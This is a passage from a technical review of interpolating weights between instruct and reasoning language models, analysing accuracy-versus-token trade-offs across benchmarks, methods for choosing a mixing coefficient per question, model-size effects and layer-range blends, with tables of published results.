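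Each of Nohara and colleagues' models went through its own reinforcement learning run, so the result may not carry over to blends, which receive no training. Whether it does is easy to test, because mode accuracy is Vote@k over all the sampled answers. If it does, Vote@k should keep rising between λ = 0.8 and 1 while Mean@k levels off or falls.

The few published voting results don't show this. In Taiqiang Wu and colleagues' AIME'25 results, Vote@64 is 83.3% at both λ = 0.8 and λ = 1. On GPQA-Diamond, Vote@8 falls from 70.2% to 67.2%, a larger drop than in Mean@8. Attempts on AIME'25 also seem to become more consistent across the whole sweep, since the gap between Vote@64 and Mean@64 is 16.7 points for the Instruct model and only 2.9 for the Thinking model.

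Three values of λ on one benchmark and a vote of eight on another can't settle the matter. A proper test would calculate Mean@k, Vote@k and mode leakage from the same stored responses at several values of λ between 0.6 and 1. AIME suits this better than GPQA-Diamond, because a multiple-choice question allows only a few different wrong answers. The test would also count unfinished responses separately. They have no final answer and so fall outside the mode, so a tight length cap could raise mode leakage even if the finished responses agreed as often as before.

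## How the curve depends on the difficulty of the questions

The same two parent models can give a nearly flat curve on grade-school arithmetic and a steep one on competition mathematics. Yang and colleagues tested blends of the Qwen3-4B Instruct and Thinking models on five benchmarks of increasing difficulty. AMC 2023, in the middle of that range, has 40 problems from the contest students take to qualify for AIME. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, with tokens per answer in brackets, and the last column gives the unweighted average of the five benchmarks.

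| λ | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.3 (349) | 93.1 (1,741) | 93.8 (3,034) | 61.7 (8,938) | 49.2 (8,384) | 78.4 (4,489) |
| 0.3 | 94.0 (383) | 95.3 (1,933) | 96.2 (3,381) | 67.5 (9,708) | 51.7 (9,280) | 80.9 (4,937) |
| 0.5 | 95.1 (1,084) | 96.1 (3,213) | 96.2 (5,138) | 73.3 (9,321) | 65.8 (10,533) | 85.3 (5,858) |
| 0.7 | 95.4 (1,222) | 96.4 (4,617) | 100 (7,501) | 82.5 (13,993) | 75.0 (16,086) | 89.9 (8,684) |
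| 1 | 95.5 (1,510) | 96.1 (6,668) | 99.4 (11,076) | 78.3 (19,241) | 71.7 (21,340) | 88.2 (11,967) |

On GSM8K, the Thinking model uses 4.3 times as many tokens as the Instruct model and gains 1.2 points. On AIME 2025 it uses 2.5 times as many and gains 22.5 points. In separate measurements of the same two models, *QA-Merging* reports gains of 0.7 points on GSM8K and 30.3 on AIME 2025.

### What each extra token adds

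Dividing the change in accuracy by the change in tokens gives the points gained per 1,000 extra tokens at each step in λ.

| | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −8.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5 | more accurate, fewer tokens | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.8 | 11.3 | 1.7 | −0.6 |
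| Average | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.5 |

The first step lengthens answers by only 9% to 11%, so small changes in accuracy produce large rates. The −8.8 for GSM8K, for example, is a drop of 0.3 points divided by 34 tokens, so it means little. The last step is more consistent, adding thousands of tokens and lowering accuracy on all four harder benchmarks.

Over the whole range from λ = 0 to 1, the ranking of the benchmarks depends on the measure.

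| | Points gained | Per 1,000 extra tokens | Per doubling of tokens | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 21% |
| MATH-500 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 43% |
| AMC 2023 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 90% |
| AIME 2024 | 16.6 | 1.6 | 15.0 | 43% |
| AIME 2025 | 22.5 | 1.7 | 16.7 | 44% |

Reasoning adds more accuracy per 1,000 tokens on GSM8K than on MATH-500 or AMC, because even the Thinking model's GSM8K answers are short. This is the relevant measure for someone who pays by the token. The gain per doubling of length, however, is lowest on GSM8K and rises with difficulty, as expected.

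### How a ceiling hides differences

A model that already scores 94% can gain at most 6 points. The last column of the table allows for this by dividing the gain by the room available:

$$\frac{A(1)-A(0)}{100-A(0)}$$

where A(λ) is accuracy in percent. By this measure, MATH-500 and the two AIME sets are almost identical. The Thinking model removes 43% or 44% of the Instruct model's errors on each, so the gap between a gain of 3.0 points and one of 22.5 mostly reflects how many errors there were to remove. The curve on GSM8K is flat even after this correction.

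The 90% for AMC is fragile because it depends on few wrong answers. The ablation table in the same paper lists four answers per AMC question, so the number of wrong answers would have fallen from ten to one out of 160. The λ = 0.7 blend answered every AMC question correctly, so a better model could not have scored higher. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) found this problem more widely when it examined 11 benchmarks with item response theory, which places question difficulty and model ability on one scale. Even the hardest questions were well below the level of the strongest models.

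### Wasted tokens and lost accuracy

Overthinking on easy questions can mean that the extra tokens are useless or that they do harm. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured the two separately. They cut a finished line of reasoning at many points and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. If P(k) is the accuracy after step k, L(k) the number of tokens up to that step, n the last step and k* the earliest step with the highest accuracy, then

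$$\text{wasted share} = 1-\frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)} \qquad \text{lost accuracy} = P(k^*)-P(n)$$

Their results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the reasoning model in the curves above, were as follows.

| | Wasted share of reasoning tokens (%) | Lost accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.3 | 1.2 |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 63.4 | 2.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 71.6 | 14.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.6 | 18.3 |

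On MATH-500, nearly nine-tenths of the reasoning came after the model had reached its best accuracy, but accuracy fell by only about one point from that peak. Across six models and four groups of benchmarks, the share of reasoning that came after the peak had a weak negative correlation with the drop in accuracy.

The formula probably overestimates the lost accuracy, because it compares the final score with the highest of many noisy ones. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly at each of 20 cuts. The highest of the 20 measured scores would average about 73%, so the formula would give a loss of 23 points even though the model's accuracy had not changed. The bias is small when accuracy is near 100%, as on MATH-500, and could be large on GPQA-Diamond.

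*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) avoided this bias by selecting problems without looking at how the reasoning ended. It used 379 MATH-500 problems on which a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model held a correct answer partway through. When the model continued four times from each of those points, accuracy fell by 3.6 points on average, and all four continuations kept the correct answer on 348 of the problems. Even a hypothetical rule that knew the right answers and stopped at the best moment would raise accuracy by only 1.8 points on a held-out set, while saving 39% of the tokens.

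Zhou and colleagues also explain why accuracy can appear to fall as reasoning gets longer. Easy problems finish early, so the answers still unfinished at high token counts come from harder problems. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished answers fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points when measured on the same answers over time, but the departure of easier problems lowered the average by 16.8 points.

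Waste was also common in other measurements. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five reasoning models generated 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after settling on a final answer. In *Think or Not?* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that skipped its reasoning lost only 1.9 points on GSM8K but 34 on AIME 2025. Stopping the reasoning once the model was confident halved the tokens and slightly raised accuracy on both benchmarks.

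This makes wasted tokens the more likely explanation for the flat GSM8K curve. It doesn't show that a blend saves tokens by removing the same waste, because lowering λ changes the reasoning from the start instead of cutting it short.

### Averages that fit no benchmark

A benchmark score is itself an average over questions of different difficulty:

$$A(\lambda)=\sum_d w_d\,a_d(\lambda)$$

where a_d(λ) is the accuracy on questions of difficulty d and w_d is the share of such questions. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that a model can improve greatly over some range of difficulty without much change in its score, if the benchmark has few questions in that range.

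Averaging across benchmarks adds another choice of weights. In the average column of Yang and colleagues' results, each step up to λ = 0.7 adds less accuracy per token than the one before, but none of the five benchmarks follows that curve. AMC gains nothing between 0.3 and 0.5, AIME 2025 gains most there, and MATH-500 has two-thirds of its total gain by 0.3.

The two AIME sets contribute 80% of the average gain in accuracy from λ = 0 to 1, although they contain only 60 of the 1,919 questions. The Thinking model gains 9.8 points with 7,478 extra tokens if each benchmark has equal weight, but 2.3 points with 2,613 extra tokens if each question has equal weight. An operator would need weights that match the questions users ask.

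Token savings have the same problem. In Yang and colleagues' summary column, the Instruct model uses 37.5% of the Thinking model's tokens and the λ = 0.3 blend uses 36%, but the blend uses more tokens than the Instruct model on all five benchmarks. The Instruct figure matches the ratio of average token counts, whereas the blend's figure matches the average of the five per-benchmark ratios.

Even within a single benchmark, thinking can help on some questions and hurt on others. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran the hybrid Qwen3 models on IFEval with thinking on and off. For the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points but changed the result on 13.5% of prompts, with 5.5% going from wrong to right and 7.9% from right to wrong. It tended to help with instructions that required counting or coordinating a whole response, and to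 hurt with exact local rules such as avoiding commas. The main run had only one answer per prompt in each mode, so some of the changes may not be repeatable.

### Splitting a benchmark by difficulty

A separate curve for each difficulty level would avoid some of this averaging. The obvious method is to group questions by the Instruct model's accuracy and then measure how much more accurate the Thinking model is on each group, but the result can be entirely false if both steps use the same Instruct answers.

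Suppose both models have a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, and an evaluator samples four answers per question. By luck, the Instruct model will get at most one right on about 31% of the questions. The evaluator calls these questions hard. The Instruct model averages 20% on them, while the Thinking model still averages 50%, an apparent gain of 30 points. On the "easy" questions, where the Instruct model got at least three right, it averages 80%, and the Thinking model appears to lose 30 points. Reasoning therefore seems to help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones, even though the two models are equally good on every question.

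*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sampled 64 answers per question from Qwen3 models and sorted the questions by accuracy. Answer length had little relation to accuracy on questions that a model got right more than 75% of the time or at most 25% of the time. On the remaining questions, accuracy peaked near the average length of a correct answer. It is plausible that extra reasoning matters most on these questions, but the pattern may partly reflect how the questions were grouped, because the study apparently used the same answers to sort the questions and to measure the effect of length. In a group selected for high accuracy, accuracy is unlikely to be low at any length that occurs often.

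They also trained a Qwen3 model to give shorter answers. They grouped questions by the original model's accuracy, then subtracted that accuracy from the new model's. Accuracy rose on many questions that the original model answered correctly 25% to 50% of the time. Some of that improvement could be the same statistical effect as in the invented example.

There are several ways to break the circle:

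- **Separate answers.** With 64 stored answers per question, 32 can define the groups and the other 32 measure accuracy. In the invented example, fresh Instruct answers would average 50% in every group and the false gain would disappear.
- **Other models.** *FinExam-10K* (2026), a benchmark of financial questions, defines difficulty for each of its 17 models from the results of the other 16.
- **Published labels.** MATH-500 has five difficulty levels, with 262 of its 500 problems in the top two. But human labels may not match what models find hard. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of twelve models.

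For a series of blends, the most neutral way to sort questions by difficulty is to use the accuracy of a third model that isn't part of the blend. Sorting by the Instruct model's accuracy, even with fresh answers, labels as hard the questions on which that model is weak, and so tends to favour the model at the other end of the curve. The groups should also stay the same for every λ, because otherwise part of the change along the curve will come from questions moving between groups.

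### Choosing λ for each question

If easy questions need little reasoning and hard ones need a lot, a separate λ for each question should beat any fixed value. The benchmark results support this mainly as a way to save tokens. For the Qwen3-4B pair, λ = 0.7 is the most accurate value tested, or within 0.1 points of it, on all five benchmarks. But the value that uses the fewest tokens while staying within 1.5 points of the best score is 0 on GSM8K, 0.3 on MATH-500, and 0.7 on AMC and AIME.

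Yang and colleagues developed two ways of choosing λ per question, under the name DAMI (dynamic model interpolation). The first, DAMI-Pref, learns from examples. The group drew about 1,000 questions from a separate mathematics dataset and recorded the accuracy and token count of several blends on each. One blend counts as better than another if its accuracy is higher by more than a small tolerance or, when they are within the tolerance, if it uses fewer tokens. A small model R learns to score each pairing of a question q with a coefficient by minimizing

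$$-\log\sigma\big(R(q,\lambda_{\text{better}})-R(q,\lambda_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a new question, the software uses the λ with the highest score. Predicting the best λ directly worked much less well, with an average accuracy of 83.3% compared with DAMI-Pref's 91.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to noise, since the apparent best λ for a question depends on a few random answers.

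The second method, DAMI-Conf, needs no training. The software makes each parent model answer immediately, without reasoning, and calculates its confidence C as the geometric mean of the highest token probability at each position in the answer. It then combines the Instruct model's confidence C_I with the Thinking model's C_T:

$$S = 1-\frac{C_I+C_T}{2}+|C_I-C_T| \qquad \lambda=\sigma\!\left(\frac{S-0.3}{0.3}\right)$$

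λ is 0.30 when both models are 95% confident, 0.66 when both are 50% confident, and 0.79 when one is 50% confident and the other 90%. The less confident model counts three times as much as the other, and disagreement always raises λ, whichever model is less confident. λ can't fall below 0.27, so this method never uses the pure Instruct model.

On one MATH-500 problem, on finding the height of a cylinder of known volume, the Thinking model used 2,846 tokens. DEER, an early-exit method that stops the reasoning once the model is confident, used 1,188. DAMI set λ to 0.4 and used 351. The differences are smaller when averaged over the five benchmarks.

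| Qwen3-4B pair | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking model | 88.2 | 11,967 |
| Router between the parents | 88.2 | 11,423 |
| Early exit (DEER) | 90.2 | 10,924 |
| Fixed λ = 0.7 | 89.9 | 8,684 |
| DAMI-Pref | 91.6 | 9,186 |
| DAMI-Conf | 90.7 | 7,920 |

DAMI-Conf and DAMI-Pref both beat early exit and routing on accuracy and tokens. Their results are closer to those of a fixed blend with λ = 0.7. On average, DAMI-Conf is more accurate than the blend and uses fewer tokens. DAMI-Pref is 1.7 points more accurate than the blend but uses 6% more tokens, although it appears to use slightly fewer in the paper's average of ratios.

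Nearly all of DAMI-Pref's lead comes from AIME 2025, where it scores 83.3% against the fixed blend's 75.0%. With four answers to each of 30 questions, that gap is ten correct answers out of 120. On AMC, the fixed blend is more accurate and uses fewer tokens. On GSM8K, both versions of DAMI score 94.5% with about 850 tokens, slightly below what random routing between the Instruct model and the λ = 0.5 blend would give.

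DAMI-Pref's lead on AIME may come from using higher values of λ than the fixed blends, rather than from matching λ to each question. The fixed blends in the comparison stop at 0.7, but in Taiqiang Wu and colleagues' AIME'25 results, accuracy was still rising steeply up to 0.8. If DAMI-Pref often chose values around 0.8 for AIME, a fixed λ of 0.8 might do as well. A simple test would be to take the λ values that DAMI chose for a benchmark and reassign them to its questions at random. Any drop in accuracy would measure the benefit of choosing λ per question.

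If that benefit is real, the fixed-λ curve still correctly describes single models, but its highest point may understate the accuracy that the two sets of weights can reach together.

Changing λ for every question also limits batching, because questions that need different weights can't share a batch on the same copy of a model. On MATH-500, Yang and colleagues found that DAMI-Pref ran 1.46 times as fast overall as the Thinking model, and DAMI-Conf 1.86 times as fast, including the time to choose λ and merge the weights.

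### Training one blend on long and short examples

*QA-Merging* tries to get the same flexibility from a single set of weights. It sampled 12 answers from each parent model to each of 128 questions, then labelled a question "long" if the reasoning model was more accurate and "short" if the non-reasoning model was. When accuracy was equal, the label matched the model with the shorter answers. It then adjusted the averaging coefficients in about a third of the layers so that the merged model's internal activity would resemble the reasoning model's on long questions and the non-reasoning model's on short ones. A correction to the remaining layers sets the overall balance between the two styles.

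Labels based on twelve answers are noisy. If both models truly have a 95% chance of answering a question correctly, the reasoning model will still score higher 29% of the time, and the question will be labeled "long" unnecessarily.

On the Qwen3-4B pair, the resulting model scored 76.4% over seven benchmarks with 5,959 tokens, compared with 73.5% and 6,222 for an equal average of the weights and 79.3% and 11,566 for the Thinking model. The calibration questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, which are also test benchmarks. The largest improvement over the equal average was 10 points on AIME 2025, which wasn't used for calibration, so the overlap can't directly explain it.

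However, the token counts show little sign of adapting to difficulty. Each figure below is a share of the Thinking model's tokens on the same benchmark.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 72% | 56% | 48% | 42% |
| *QA-Merging* | 71% | 52% | 41% | 42% |

A model that reasoned briefly on easy questions and at length on hard ones would keep a small share of the tokens on GSM8K and a large share on AIME. Both merged models do the reverse, in nearly the same proportions. The calibration seems to have produced a fixed blend that is more accurate than the plain average but divides its tokens between easy and hard questions in much the same way.

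## How the curve depends on model size and model pair

The curve bends at different points for different parent models, even on the same benchmark. Taiqiang Wu and colleagues describe three stages. The closing tag goes from rare to nearly universal in the second stage, which covers a different range of λ for each pair of models.

| Pair | Second stage (λ) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B Instruct and Thinking | 0.4 to 0.6 |
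| Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct and Thinking | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.4 to 0.8 |

The reasoning model in the Llama pair is a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on answers from R1, its much larger reasoning model. Accuracy peaked at around λ = 0.8 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 pair and between 0.8 and 0.95 for the 30-billion-parameter pair. Taiqiang Wu and colleagues infer that larger models may need a larger share of the reasoning model.

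### Testing the inference about size

The ranges are coarse because the group tested no 30-billion-parameter blend between λ = 0.6 and 0.8. On GPQA-Diamond, 90.1% of the larger pair's answers contain the tag at λ = 0.6. A finer measure is the halfway point, the λ at which half of the answers contain the tag. If the log-odds of the tag rise linearly between tested values, the halfway point is 0.48 to 0.49 for the smaller pair on all three benchmarks, and 0.56 to 0.60 for the larger pair. So the tag appears later in the larger pair, at a λ roughly 0.1 higher.

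Accuracy mostly doesn't follow the tag. The next table shows the percentage of the accuracy gap between Instruct and Thinking that each blend closes.

| λ | AIME'25, 4B | AIME'25, 30B | GPQA-Diamond, 4B | GPQA-Diamond, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17 | 16 | 31 | 46 |
| 0.4 | 27 | 29 | 82 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 47 | 50 | 95 | 105 |
| 0.6 | 72 | 58 | 102 | 109 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 95 | 102 | 105 |

Only the AIME'25 results at λ = 0.6 clearly support the inference. At λ = 0.5, the two pairs have recovered about the same share of the gap on AIME'25, although 60% of the smaller pair's answers contain the tag and none of the larger pair's do.

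The comparison of the best values of λ is even weaker. The group tested 0.9 and 0.95 only on the larger pair, so it could not have found a peak at those values for the smaller pair. On GPQA-Diamond, every blend of the larger pair with λ from 0.5 to 0.95 scores within 1.2 points of the best.

Lan and colleagues tested the same two pairs and saw both jump between λ = 0.6 and 0.7. In their two examples of a blend that is more accurate than the Thinking model and uses fewer tokens, λ is 0.8 for the smaller pair and 0.7 for the larger, the reverse of what the inference predicts. The position of the jump varied about as much with benchmark difficulty as with model size. With the larger pair, most of the gain came between 0.60 and 0.63 on AIME 2024 and between 0.61 and 0.65 on AIME 2025, but began only around 0.69 on HMMT 2025, a harder competition.

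The 30-billion-parameter pair may not be the larger one in the relevant sense. Its models are mixture-of-experts models, which split each feed-forward part into many "experts" and send each token through only a few of them. About 3 billion weights are active per token, fewer than in the 4-billion-parameter model. The two Qwen3 pairs also differ in relative weight distance (3.8% for the 30-billion-parameter pair, 7.9% for the 4-billion-parameter pair), and the Llama pair has a different training recipe.

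A much larger pair breaks the trend of thresholds rising with model size. In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) blended DeepSeek-V3-0324, a non-reasoning model, with DeepSeek-R1. Both have 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active per token. Blends usually produced the closing tag once R1's share reached about 0.504. Token counts rose steeply around the same point, while general reasoning performance tended to improve smoothly. If size alone raised the threshold, it should have been well above the 0.56 to 0.60 of the 30-billion-parameter pair. A difference in method might have lowered it, because Klagges and colleagues forced every answer to begin with the opening tag, which may push a blend towards reasoning.

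### A weak non-reasoning endpoint

Yang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained mathematics model, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, with tokens per answer in brackets.

| λ | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.3 (1,007) | 52.0 (1,268) | 42.5 (1,463) | 20.0 (1,470) | 3.3 (1,104) |
| 0.3 | 85.5 (379) | 76.8 (1,501) | 57.5 (1,817) | 23.3 (3,459) | 16.7 (4,485) |
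| 0.5 | 91.9 (617) | 83.6 (2,338) | 72.5 (4,462) | 20.0 (15,330) | 20.0 (10,665) |
| 0.7 | 91.2 (902) | 88.2 (3,243) | 85.0 (4,867) | 36.7 (18,693) | 30.0 (17,169) |
| 1 | 89.6 (1,886) | 86.0 (5,881) | 87.5 (8,600) | 43.3 (17,887) | 30.0 (21,681) |

On GSM8K, the blend at λ = 0.5 is 2.3 points more accurate than the reasoning model and uses 67% fewer tokens. On AIME 2024, the blend at λ = 0.7 is 6.6 points less accurate than the reasoning model and uses 806 more tokens.

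The choice of weak endpoint affects the left side of the curve most. Going from λ = 0 to 0.3 adds 30 points on GSM8K and shortens answers by 62%, and none of them contain thinking tags. This looks more like learning to answer the question and stop than like reasoning. Han Wu and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt and measured 88.9% accuracy with 130 tokens for the same pretrained model on GSM8K. So the prompt may account for a large part of the pretrained model's apparent weakness, and therefore for much of the steep rise at the start of the curve.

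A low left end also makes the blends look better than they are. On MATH-500, the λ = 0.5 blend of this pair scores 24 points above random routing between its parents, compared with 2 points for the Qwen3-4B pair. Most of that difference is due to how poorly this pair's pretrained model does on its own.

On hard problems the pretrained model contributes little, and as a blend moves toward the reasoning model, its responses can get longer before they get more accurate. On AIME 2024, the λ = 0.5 blend is about 20 points below random routing.

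These AIME figures are less precise than they look. Yang and colleagues describe eight rounds of sampling, but every AIME and AMC score in the table corresponds to a whole number of correct answers, as it would if the model answered each question only once. If so, the λ = 0.7 blend solved 11 AIME 2024 problems and the reasoning model solved 13.

The threshold also varies by benchmark within this pair, even though model size is fixed. At λ = 0.5, thinking tags appear in 71% of GSM8K answers, 13% of MATH-500 answers and no AIME answers. The λ at which half the answers contain thinking tags is therefore below 0.5 on GSM8K, but it is 0.7 on AIME 2024. This gap is larger than the difference between the two Qwen3 pairs.

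### Results from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters

Han Wu and colleagues published the first broad comparison across model sizes in March 2025, using pairs with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek made all four reasoning models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. Task arithmetic is the easiest method to compare across sizes because the group always used a coefficient of 0.7, which should be equivalent to plain interpolation at λ = 0.7 for these pairs. The accuracy columns compare the reasoning model with the merged one, and the token column shows the relative change in token count, averaged over GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

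| Size | Non-reasoning model | Change in tokens | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math | −69% | 69.6 → 62.6 | 20.0 → 10.0 |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math | −48% | 87.4 → 83.4 | 23.3 → 20.0 |
| 14B | Qwen2.5 (general) | −5% | 89.0 → 85.4 | 50.0 → 33.3 |
| 32B | Qwen2.5 (general) | −19% | 89.2 → 87.6 | 60.0 → 50.0 |

Han Wu and colleagues concluded that long reasoning is hard to transfer to small models through merging, while large merged models largely keep their accuracy but use only slightly fewer tokens. Lowering the merging coefficient to 0.3 shortened answers by 58.6% but reduced the AIME 2024 score by 30 points.

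The drop in savings occurs where the non-reasoning endpoint changes from a mathematics model to a general one. Savings shrink with size among the mathematics pairs but grow with size among the general pairs. *Activation-Guided Consensus Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) used the same endpoints at the same four sizes, so the effects of model size and endpoint type can't be separated in its results either. Accuracy is more consistent, with the larger model losing less in both groups of pairs. But each AIME score is based on 30 answers, and the 14B and 32B losses differ by two problems.

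The reasoning models also differed in how much their output could be shortened. On GSM8K, the 1.5B model averaged 2,744 tokens and the 14B model averaged 559. The group capped reasoning models at 10,240 tokens, which probably lowered their AIME scores. Under that cap, the 7B reasoning model scored 23.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 43.3% in Yang and colleagues' tests.

At 14B, an equal average of the two models lengthened answers by 14.7% and scored 46.7% on AIME 2024, unexpectedly higher than the blend with a 0.7 share of the reasoning model (λ = 0.7). The same reversal appears at 32B. Accuracy and length could both fall between λ = 0.5 and 0.7, but an unreported difference in how the group built or ran the models seems at least as likely an explanation.

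Other results at 32B show how the training recipe can affect merging when model size is fixed. QwQ-32B is a second reasoning model trained from Qwen2.5-32B, using reinforcement learning. Averaging the two equally gave a model almost indistinguishable from QwQ, with 3,754 tokens on MATH-500 against QwQ's 3,755. Averaging QwQ with the R1-distilled model gave a score of only 47.7% on GSM8K, where each parent scores about 96%. Adding Qwen2.5-32B to that average brought the score back to 94.9%. Han Wu and colleagues attribute the low score of the two-model average to the parents' different training.

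### What later work changed

Another paper contradicts the most dramatic result at 1.5B. Han Wu and colleagues found that an equal average of the two models scored 26.6% on GSM8K and 12.2% on MATH-500. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* reports 76.8% and 68.2% for an equal average of the same checkpoints. Averaging the same two checkpoints always gives the same weights, apart from rounding, so model size can't explain the difference, but a merging error, the prompt or the scoring rule could.

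Layer-by-layer methods have also improved on the early results for small models. In *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging*, the best 1.5B merge averaged 48.8% over six mathematics benchmarks with 2,126 tokens, while the reasoning model averaged 47.3% with 5,276. These averages give a 60% reduction in tokens, which doesn't match the 93.1% in the abstract. *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* reports 20.0% on AIME 2024, the same as the 1.5B reasoning model, with an average of 411 tokens across its benchmarks. That is surprisingly short, since even the pretrained parent averages 643. Even so, both results suggest that 1.5B models are not simply too small for merging to work.

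Results depend on the model pair even when the same group applies the same method. *QA-Merging* shortened answers by 70.5% and raised accuracy by 0.6 points on a pair whose reasoning model averages 44.3% accuracy, but it shortened answers by only 48.5% on its Qwen3 pair.

Few newer studies show how model size affects the curve, because many still use Qwen3-4B. For example, *GRIP* (Wu and Lin, 2026) learns a separate mixing coefficient for each of 74 parts of that model. Its plain blend uses λ = 0.8, a value taken from Taiqiang Wu and colleagues. That blend averaged 75.7% over five benchmarks, compared with 76.0% for the Thinking model, and used 15% fewer tokens. This result agrees with the earlier sweeps of the pair but isn't evidence about other pairs.

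*Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) extends the evidence to Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. On a summarization task, reasoning length fell from 1,923 to 1,137 tokens as the merge ratio rose from 0 to 0.75, while the score rose from 89.0 to 92.4. All of the answers still contained reasoning. A higher ratio seems to mean less weight on the reasoning model. If so, the merged model still produced explicit reasoning when the reasoning model's share was only 0.25, far below the Qwen3 thresholds. The merges also involved further training for the task, so the result isn't directly comparable to a sweep between two released models.

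The paper's way of measuring length would help any comparison of pairs. A mean reasoning length mixes how often a model reasons with how long it reasons when it does:

$$\text{length when reasoning} = \frac{\text{mean reasoning length}}{\text{share of answers with reasoning}}$$

where answers without reasoning count as zero in the mean. A blend that reasons for 8,000 tokens on half of its answers has the same mean as one that always reasons for 4,000.

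### A comparison that would isolate size

A clean test of the effect of model size needs one model family in several sizes, all dense or all mixture-of-experts, with the same kind of non-reasoning endpoint and the same training recipe for every reasoning model. Three sizes would be too few, because even if size had no effect, the three thresholds would increase with size one time in six by chance.

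The test also needs a common scale for λ, because the choice of scale can reverse the verdict. For the two Qwen3 pairs on AIME'25:

| Measure | 4B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| λ where half of the answers contain the closing tag | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| λ where the blend has closed half of the accuracy gap | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Relative distance moved from Instruct when half contain the tag | 3.9% | 2.3% |

The larger pair requires more of the reasoning model by the first measure, the same amount by the second, and a smaller change by the third, which multiplies λ by the relative weight distance. Researchers should therefore choose their measure before running the sweep and use the same fine grid of λ at every size.

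Comparisons between model sizes also need to match question difficulty. A fixed benchmark is easier for a larger model, and Lan and colleagues found that easier benchmarks have lower thresholds, so the difference in difficulty could hide a real effect of size. One remedy is to choose questions for each size so that the parents' accuracies are similar across sizes, then measure the blends on newly sampled answers.

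Finally, the study should include two reasoning models of the same size with different recipes, as Han Wu and colleagues did at 32B. The gap between the two models' thresholds would show how much the recipe alone can move the curve. A trend across model sizes would have to be clearly larger than that gap to be attributed to size.

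## Interpolating only some layers

Sweeping λ over the whole model shows how much of the reasoning model a blend needs, but not which layers matter. Layer-range interpolation is meant to show that.

### One coefficient for each layer

Number the layers from 0 and write θ^(ℓ) for the weights in layer ℓ. In the most general blend, each layer has its own mixing coefficient:

$$\theta^{(\ell)} = \lambda_\ell\,\theta^{(\ell)}_{\text{reasoning}} + (1-\lambda_\ell)\,\theta^{(\ell)}_{\text{non-reasoning}}$$

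A uniform blend uses the same coefficient λ in every layer, while a layer-range test sets λ_ℓ = λ inside the chosen range and zero outside it. Agarwal and colleagues divided the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B into four blocks of nine and gave each block its own coefficient. Using separate coefficients raised the hypervolume of their instruction and mathematics merges on held-out questions by 12% when their search method chose the coefficients, but by only 2% when they picked them at random.

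To test layer ranges, an experimenter picks several of equal width before seeing any results and builds one blend for each. The template, decoding settings and length cap stay fixed, as in a whole-model sweep. The experimenter also has to decide how to treat weights that belong to no layer. The table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, for example, holds about a tenth of Qwen3-4B's weights. If the whole-model blend averages this table and the partial blends don't, the comparison mixes the effect of the table with the effect of the layers.

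### Thirds of Qwen3-4B

Taiqiang Wu and colleagues blended one-third or two-thirds of the layers in Qwen3-4B at λ = 0.8. These are their AIME'25 results.

| Blended layers | Mean@64 (%) | Pass@64 (%) | Vote@64 (%) | Tokens | Thinking ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Instruct) | 46.6 | 76.7 | 63.3 | 15,097 | 0.0 |
| 0–11 | 42.5 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 32,151 | 0.0 |
| 12–23 | 54.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 | 20,679 | 10.6 |
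| 24–35 | 51.4 | 80.0 | 63.3 | 14,987 | 31.2 |
| 0–23 | 59.1 | 93.3 | 70.0 | 18,044 | 48.1 |
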